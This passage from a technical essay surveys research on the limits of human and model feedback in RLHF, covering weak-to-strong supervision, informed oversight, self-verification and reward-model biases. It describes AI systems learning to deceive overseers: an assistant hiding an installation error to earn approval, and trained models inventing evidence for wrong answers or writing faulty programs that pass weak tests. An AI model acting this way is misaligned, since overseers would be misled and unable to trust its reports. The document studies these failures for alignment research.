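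share of gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

where each term is an accuracy. In an experiment on images, for example, the labeller was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap.

A student can surpass its labeller because it already knows a lot from pretraining, and imperfect labels may be enough to show it which task to perform. On 22 language tasks, students recovered at least 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of these reward models but did not train policies on them.

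The students also copied some of their labellers' errors. On a task with two possible labels, a student that is always right agrees with its labeller as often as the labeller is right, and the actual students agreed more often than that. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

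Burns and colleagues suspected that students mostly copy the errors that are easy to imitate, and they tested this with artificial labellers. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, which is a long list of numbers for each question. The labeller used only the first part of each list, while the student used all of it and so could reproduce the labeller's answers exactly. The student barely improved on the labeller and copied many of its errors.

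They then started from correct labels and flipped some at random until the error rate was the same as before. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a classifier that used the first 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as the classifier's unflipped labels, having averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

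This is the same effect as in the Bradley-Terry example. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, and the flips are random, most labels remain correct for every kind of question. An error that follows a pattern can affect most of the labels wherever the pattern applies, and then nothing in the labels contradicts it. With unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them would copy its labeller perfectly and recover none of the gap.

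In two further tests, Burns and colleagues made the pattern easier to find. When they put the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. When they wrote the labeller's answer into each prompt, students recovered 0.2% of the gap, against around 20% on the original tasks. An extra training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions raised recovery to nearly 80% on the original tasks, but only to about 5% when the prompt contained the labeller's answer.

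This is a problem for human labels, because a preference for long or assertive answers is easy to imitate when length and tone are visible in the text. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to be much better at predicting people than their student models were at predicting small models. When a student surpasses its labeller, the extra knowledge comes from the student's own pretraining, and a policy built from the same pretrained model may already have it.

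### Judges who know less than the policy

In these experiments the student learned from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers move towards whatever the judge rewards, which makes gaps in the judge's knowledge more dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, calls the resulting problem informed oversight.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who wants an agent to maximise some quantity U and rewards each output with an estimate of its value. If this estimate is efficient relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors, the agent does best by pursuing U. If the agent can predict them, it may do better by producing outputs that the overseer overrates.

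This can happen even when the overseer is more capable than the agent, because the judgement may depend on one fact the overseer doesn't know. Suppose a judge rewards original paintings, and an agent submits a copy of an obscure work. The judge may be a far better painter than the agent and still approve the copy if they have never seen the original. To judge reliably, they would need to know what the agent knows about where the picture came from.

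The filter result implies that a judge who gives right answers and plausible wrong ones the same score can remove only the obvious errors, so the judge cannot detect any of the errors that remain. The outcome is worse if the judge slightly prefers the plausible wrong answers, perhaps because the right ones are stated with some uncertainty.

If the judge rejected every answer they could not verify, they would exclude many undetectable errors, but also every answer that is right for reasons they cannot follow. The policy could then never outperform the judge's understanding. Asking the policy to explain its answers helps if the explanations make errors easier to find. But the judge also has to assess the explanations, and a policy can learn to write convincing explanations of wrong answers.

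### Labels based on part of what happened

Even an expert labeller may not see everything the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs graphics software by typing commands. The installation fails, and the assistant can either leave the error message on the screen or add a command that hides it. A labeller who sees no error message cannot tell whether the installation succeeded.

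The labeller in this model forms a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. If s is what happened, O(s) is what the labeller saw and G is the true value, the reward model learns

G_obs(s) = average of G over everything the labeller thinks may have happened, given O(s)

up to a constant. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error message 0, and a failure with a hidden one −1, because the user discovers it later. If the labeller thinks a silent run has an 80% chance of having worked, every silent run gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8 points. Hiding the error then scores 7.8 and showing it scores 0, although showing it is better. More comparisons do not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

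Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to people than the truly best policy because it makes them overestimate its results by more. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy makes its results worse in order to correct people's underestimates. In the example, a successful silent installation is worth 10 but scores only 7.8. If the assistant proves its success with a long log, the attention the log demands from the user lowers the run's value by half a point, but the run scores 9.5. Training therefore favours the log, although the user would be better off without it.

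Their main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the labeller sees. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house may sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation, or keep carrying a broom through the living room so that his parents notice, which is overjustification. Emmons adds that the definitions do not require the policy to reason about people's beliefs. Trial and error is enough, because training reinforces whatever earns approval.

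If developers knew what the labeller believed, they could interpret the feedback correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it by video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot to do that instead.

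Lang and Forré describe each behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball", and give each feature an unknown value. A labeller's feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the labeller believes the feature is present. Each piece of feedback is a linear equation, and with enough different beliefs one can solve for the values. If the labellers mistake every near miss for a grasp, one can solve for the value they place on a grasp but not the value they place on a near miss. A second camera at the side would let them recognise near misses, and their feedback would then supply the missing equation.

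Once these values are known, a system that can tell what really happened can calculate the right reward even for behaviour the labeller misjudged. The method could separate people's values from their factual errors, but it needs an accurate account of the labellers' beliefs, which nobody has for realistic tasks. Lang and Forré suggest approximating one with the internal representations of language models, but they have not yet tested this. Even a perfect account may not be enough, since Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

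### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of failure occurs in ordinary RLHF. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and another to solve programming problems. The first model chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice.

The study used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the study's human judges, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

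The judges then assessed answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a question and its passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take around 15 minutes to read in full. The table shows how often they misjudged an answer, and how often they approved a wrong answer on the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

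| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but it led them to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' tests. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

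*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found a simpler reason for much of the effect. During training on the passage questions, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. They therefore could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

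The policy was missing most of the passage too. The code cut each passage so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. In the re-examiners' reproduction, the trained policy settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues told the re-examiners that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges cannot check long texts either. But their paper does not mention the limit and presents the set-up as standard practice.

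The re-examination then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. It also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When the passage was removed but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference.

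The human results are valid for the particular models tested, but they are poor evidence about RLHF in general. The re-examiners did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although that model had also learned without the passages. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

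The programming result is less affected. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The re-examiners did not retrain this model. Here the reward really was a checker that accepted some wrong programs. According to the filter result, training with such a checker should have made right programs more frequent, along with wrong ones that pass easy tests. Accuracy barely rose, so training must have favoured the wrong ones, but nobody has yet shown how much the cut-off text contributed to this.

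## Can a model correct itself when no new information comes in?

In the cases so far, a policy learned something it did not know only when someone supplied a solution, a label or a more capable judge. Developers also use methods that seem to add no new information. They fit a reward model to comparisons that could have trained the policy directly, or have a model grade its own answers. Both methods often work, although information theory appears to rule this out.

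### The objection

Suppose that people's preferences T determine a set of labelled comparisons D, that a reward model r learns about T only from D, and that a policy π learns about T only from r. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(T; π) ≤ I(T; r) ≤ I(T; D)

where I(T; D) is the mutual information between T and D, a measure of how much D reveals about T. The pretrained model counts as fixed here, since the reward model and the policy both start from it. Each step can lose information about what people prefer, and neither can add any. The policy may write millions of new answers during training, but their scores come from r, so they reveal nothing about T that r did not already contain. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore ask why anyone bothers with a reward model instead of fitting the policy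 to the comparisons.

When a model judges itself, there are no comparisons. Its scores depend only on its own parameters, so by the same inequality, training on them cannot create information that the model lacked, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) points out.

The objection is correct, but a model can have the information that determines an answer without having worked out the answer. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so calculating them adds no information in this sense, but the result is still useful to someone who needs to know that they are 89 and 97. The inequality doesn't account for the work of calculation, or guarantee that a method makes the best use of its data. A model might therefore get better at anything it can work out from what it has already learned, but not at bare facts it never learned.

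Checking two proposed factors of a number takes one multiplication, while finding them takes a search. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising a right answer than at producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures it by having a model draw N answers and pick the one it judges best. The gap is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of a single draw.

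### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues call a model's score for its own answer a self-reward. Sharpening is any process that moves the model's probability towards answers with a high self-reward. The self-reward could be a written judgement, or the share of samples that end in the same answer. Most of their theory uses the log-probability of the whole response under the base policy:

r_self(y) = log π₀(y)

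A policy already favours its probable responses, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can still miss the most probable response. Suppose a model opens a solution in one of two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The most probable continuation of the first opening has a probability of 40%, so the whole response has a probability of 24%. The most probable continuation of the second has a probability of 90%, which gives 36%. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces the 24% response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is probably no fast general method.

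Let y*(x) be the base policy's most probable response to a prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. A δ below one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding then always finds y*(x).

Correctness does not appear in this definition. If we put the self-reward into the formula for the optimal policy, exp(r/λ) becomes π₀ to the power 1/λ, so

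π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/λ)

At λ = 1, sharpening squares every probability and rescales the results. The policy that answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 60% and "Auckland" 10% ends up at 20%, 78% and 2%. If "Canberra" had started at 60% and "Sydney" at 30%, "Canberra" would have risen to 78%. So for one-word answers, sharpening has the same effect as majority voting.

Longer responses leave more room for correction. A wrong final answer may come from hundreds of different solutions, each very improbable, while the right one comes mostly from a single standard solution. The wrong answer then wins a vote over sampled responses, but the most probable response is right. The opposite can also happen, so correction depends on whether responses with high self-reward tend to be correct on the task.

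Self-correction also depends on how often the model generates the best-scoring response. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, the response coverage described earlier, calculated for the most probable response, y*(x), instead of the best one. They prove that, for the hardest families of models, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C, up to a logarithmic factor. Fine-tuning on the best of N responses, with N around C/ε, comes close to this minimum.

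In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with response length. Deliberate exploration can avoid depending on C when the policies have a simple mathematical structure, though this guarantee again covers only the number of queries to the model, not the amount of computation.

The experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024 on mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat a single random response for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many of them. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on their own selected responses. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they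 cover only combinations where selection had already looked promising, and each comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

In some cases more samples made the results worse. One reason was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The other was that selection favoured short responses, which tend to have higher probabilities because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, this favoured responses that skipped the working.

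### Two routes from the same comparisons

Sharpening answers the objection for a model that judges itself. Reward models raise a different puzzle, because their training labels do contain new information, and the policy could learn from those labels directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with no separate reward model. Researchers call this the offline route. In the online route, a reward model scores new answers from the policy.

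In an idealised case the two routes give exactly the same policy. Suppose every candidate reward model has the form r(y) = log p(y) for some policy p that the language model can represent. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons then selects one such policy, p̂, and the offline route stops there. The online route goes on to look for the policy π with the highest average reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over many answers. It maximises

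Σ π(y) log p̂(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y) = −KL(π‖p̂)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when π equals p̂, so reinforcement learning only recovers the policy that the offline route already produced. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline and online routes used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. In the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training without any new human labels even improved a policy already trained offline.

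Other researchers had proposed several explanations for this advantage. One is that online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but here both routes used the same penalty. Another is that the extra samples, though redundant, make optimisation easier, but the win rate hardly changed when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts on which the reward model labelled samples.

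Reward models may also make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from a single policy, online training from the original model only matched offline training, but it still improved the policy that had already been trained offline. Reward models also ranked unfamiliar answers better than policies did. Since they ranked familiar answers better too, this mostly leaves open why they rank answers better in the first place. These factors may all contribute, but none seems to explain the whole difference.

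The hypothesis that survived is that if people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a neural network may find that rule from fewer examples than it would need to learn how to write answers that satisfy it. Many policies fit a limited set of comparisons, but reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the reward model adds no information about preferences. It gives a better guess about the cases that the comparisons leave open, and this advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

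Two findings support this. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the policy's size, so judging summaries seems simpler than writing them. Second, the online advantage shrank or disappeared on two tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. It shrank to about one point when the summaries had only two words, and it disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference.

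The ROUGE-L result is the weaker of the two, because a reward model without access to the reference would predict the score poorly whichever hypothesis is true. All of this evidence also comes from one kind of task and one family of small models.

### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

It is tempting to go further and say that a policy judges badly because it has to learn to generate as well. Any policy can serve as a reward model if we score an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

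r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. These implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. Raising the score of a right answer means raising its probability, so it seems an implicit reward model must learn to produce right answers before it can recognise them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can score right answers above wrong ones without becoming likely to generate them. The score depends only on how training changes an answer's probability. If training moves "Canberra" from 30% to 40% and "Sydney" from 60% to 52%, "Canberra" gets a positive score and "Sydney" a negative one, although "Sydney" is still the more frequent reply. They prove that a model can score every right answer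 above every wrong one by a margin of δ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, a right answer that started at one in a million can stay below three in a million.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe no fast method can find one in every network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. Yet the implicit model never generated a valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

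This refutes the claim that implicit reward models rank badly because they must also learn to generate. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about policies, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation-verification gap may still explain why policies trained through a reward model turn out better. But it weakens one piece of evidence for that hypothesis, the lower accuracy of implicit reward models. Swamy and colleagues had taken this as a sign that these models were learning something more complex, while Razin and colleagues offer the explanation that they depend more on the exact words of an answer. In one test, implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly but got about 98% of paraphrased pairs the wrong way round, while explicit reward models made no mistakes on either.

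The experiment also shows that a gap may be of little use. This model has complementary knowledge relative to its own output, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning could not use it, because the model never samples a valid route. The model also needed labelled examples to learn to check routes.

### The odds of overturning a majority

Most models that check their own work get no such training. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can at least choose between answers it has already written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker judged one solution for each distinct answer as sound or flawed, without seeing how many votes each answer had. A fixed rule then chose an answer judged sound or kept the majority answer. The checker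 was either the model that had written the solutions or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model.

The vote is itself evidence, so a checker should overturn it only if its verdict is strong enough to outweigh it. Suppose three samples give one answer and the fourth gives another. On a development set of GSM8K problems, answers with three votes out of four were right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. Answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time, or about 0.11 to 1. The first odds are 32.4 times the second.

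The strength of a verdict is its likelihood ratio,

Λ = P(judged sound | right) / P(judged sound | wrong)

By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "sound" multiplies an answer's odds of being right by Λ. Λ must exceed 32.4 to justify choosing the single-vote answer. The threshold falls to 9.7 when the votes split two, one and one, and is 1 for a two-two tie.

When the models checked their own solutions, Λ was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on the harder MATH-500. With a ratio of 1.6, the majority answer in a three-to-one vote still has 20 times the odds of its rival. Even if the checker also marks the majority's solution as flawed, the combined ratio is at most 2.3. For the larger model's verdicts, Λ was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

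| Problems | Majority vote | Self-check | Larger checker | Larger checker, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong answers and made 57 right answers wrong, while checking by the larger model corrected 61 and made 2 wrong. The loss from self-checking on JEEBench is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the last column, the larger model reasoned and named its choice without the structured form that Agrawal and colleagues designed. That form made the checker reject too many right answers, especially on hard problems.

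In its self-checks, the model often found the relevant evidence but misread it. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each mowing after the first four. The model copied this condition word for word, then approved a solution that charged $4 for every mowing. In 83% of 41 self-checks on problems altered to defeat the obvious method, the model discussed the altered condition and still approved the solution that got it wrong. We would expect this from a shared error, since the misreading that produced the solution also affects the check.

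Why the larger checker succeeded is less clear. It differed from the smaller models in family, size and training, so strength and independence may both have mattered. It may also have solved the problems itself and picked the matching answer, a possibility that remains open because its accuracy alone was not tested. It had helped vet the altered problems, so it could already solve those, but its structured checks still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the unaltered ones. A larger model brings in knowledge from its own training, so its success is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

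Aggarwal and colleagues' small policy gained 3.6 points when trained with an untrained copy of itself as the judge. This gain may be compatible with the results above, because a majority vote is much harder to improve on than a single reply. If an answer is right half the time, an approving verdict with a ratio of 1.6 raises the probability that it is right to 62%, so training towards approved answers could help even when the verdicts are too weak to overturn a majority. But the ratio is an average, and it is probably lowest on prompts where the policy's most common answer is wrong.

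Models may also rate their own output above other work of the same quality, a bias called self-preference. When the same policy wrote every answer being compared, a uniform bias cancels out, but leniency towards the policy's typical mistakes does not.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree

The odds in this calculation depend on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. Voting works well when wrong answers differ from one another, because then only the right answer collects many votes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much wrong answers varied in 74,944 responses to mathematics and science questions. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so Althoubi could compare the two modes with identical parameters.

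The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, it equals

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", for example, the result is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4.

With reasoning on, this probability rose on all five benchmarks for both model sizes, typically by about 0.13. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion one. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison, but the rise remained when only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice were compared, in all nine cases with enough such problems. Many of the ten differences would be inconclusive alone, so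 the evidence comes from all ten being increases.

Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least on problems the model finds hard. This matters for any training method that uses the majority answer as its reward. Overall, however, reasoning made voting only slightly worse, because it also prevents many errors. It cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%, which roughly offset the harm.

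Other signs of confidence did no better than agreement. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighting method, and none significantly beat an unweighted vote. In a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, a high probability for the final answer's tokens raised the predicted chance of correctness when the 8-billion-parameter model did not reason, and lowered it when it did. Reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability may show only how firmly the answer was settled. For sharpening, Huang, Block and colleagues used the probability of the whole response, which is a different quantity, but this result suggests that a self-reward that works for a model in one mode may fail in another.

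### Training on a model's own judgements

Mathematics may be hard for a model to self-check, because judging a solution often means repeating the reasoning that went wrong. But a reader of fiction can notice a muddled plot without being able to write a good one. When Qwen3 models chose the best from several stories they had written, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single drafts. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

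Motwani and colleagues used this gap to create a reward. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the policy's stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The comparisons start with one criterion, such as the coherence of the plot, and training adds another every 100 steps. Adding criteria matters because when the model trained on only one, the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, even though it kept improving on that criterion. When the frozen copy instead gave each story an absolute score against a fixed list of criteria, the reward rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve.

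Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In automatic comparisons between each trained model and its own starting point, the trained model's win rate rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits the idea that larger models have more unused ability to judge, but the baseline was different at each size, and the annotators assessed only one size. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against the untrained 14-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to 27.9%, so it did not make up for the difference in size.

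The method uses no human ratings and no stronger model during training, but people write the criteria. These contain information about what readers value, and the model might not have applied them unprompted. This human contribution is easier to see in a second experiment, on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where the same method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 14.6%. The model judged its own answers, but it used 13 general criteria that Motwani and colleagues had drawn up from the benchmark's own marking schemes, so it had a summary of what earns marks.

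## What does a reward model inherit from the language model it is built on?

A reward model trained on human comparisons gets information that a model judging its own outputs lacks, but the comparisons cover only a small part of what it will later score. For everything else, its scores depend largely on the language model it was built on, which is often the same one the policy started from.

### Scoring every token

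Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this inheritance in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using questions that have no right answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In their method, the reward model scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer. This ranks all one-token answers, regardless of which ones a policy would sample. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

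The 2026 study covers ten reward models from the upper part of RewardBench, a widely used leaderboard. Six were built on Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and four on Gemma 2 models with 2 or 27 billion. Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst. Each set of 27 combines three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word. To save computation, the team scored only words from a dictionary that psychologists developed to analyse texts, instead of the whole vocabulary. The dictionary lists words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

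On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the reward models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

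A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score the words themselves more than the values.

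### From pretraining to reward model

The ten reward models also differ in ways other than their origin, such as size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference between Gemma and Llama in the language models themselves. They computed the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the 54 questions. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

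They also compared the two language models over the whole vocabulary. They started from the implicit reward described in the previous section, log(q/p), which here compares one language model, q, with another, p. It can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score(y) = ½ ( p(y) + q(y) ) log( q(y) / p(y) )

With Gemma as p and Llama as q, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models alone seem unlikely to solve the problem.

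In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. When they trained on Skywork, a collection of 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection, the gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

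That figure applies to one pair of models and one pair of values. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two had not closed after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another research group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. But their training was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too. Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so full fine-tuning might give a different figure.

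One-word answers to questions about values may also exaggerate the importance of the starting model, because the comparisons contain so little information about them. *PoEM* (2026) examined the scores that a Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters gave to ordinary answers. A weighted combination of five smaller reward models, built on Llama and Qwen models but trained on the same comparisons, explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores between answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. Part of this difference may come from accuracy, since the five scored higher on an accuracy benchmark than the four of the nine that have a score on it. Still, the comparisons clearly shape much of what a reward model does.

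### What an inherited preference would do to a policy

Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, and a preference for freedom over love is not a mistake. Their study therefore does not show that reward models inherit factual errors or pass them on. But we can calculate what would follow if they did. Suppose the score is the sum of a part s(y) learned from the comparisons and an inherited part that favours whatever the base policy finds probable:

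r(y) = s(y) + c log π₀(y)

Here c measures how much of the original model's preference survives training. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/λ) exp( s(y)/λ )

The inherited part has the same effect as sharpening. If the policy generates "Sydney" twice as often as "Canberra", the lead that "Canberra" needs from the learned part rises from 0.69λ to 0.69(λ + c). Without the inherited part, a low enough KL penalty λ would make any lead sufficient, but with it the lead must always exceed 0.69c.

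Inheritance matters on questions that the comparisons do not cover, where the learned part of the score is about equal for both answers. The reward model then scores "Sydney" higher because the base policy does. If enough comparisons covered this question, inheritance would make no difference, because the Bradley-Terry loss would set one answer's total lead over the other to match the labellers' choices.

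The size of c for factual errors is unknown, but some preference for familiar text survives training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models built on the same language model ranked that model's answers, or those of a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The effect was slight, but it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

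A reward model can also inherit useful abilities from its starting model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the same comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is known for its mathematical ability, scored 71.6% on the mathematical prompts. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%, and even one built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 69.9%. A well-chosen starting model can therefore give a reward model knowledge that the comparisons do not contain.

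### A reward model from a different starting model

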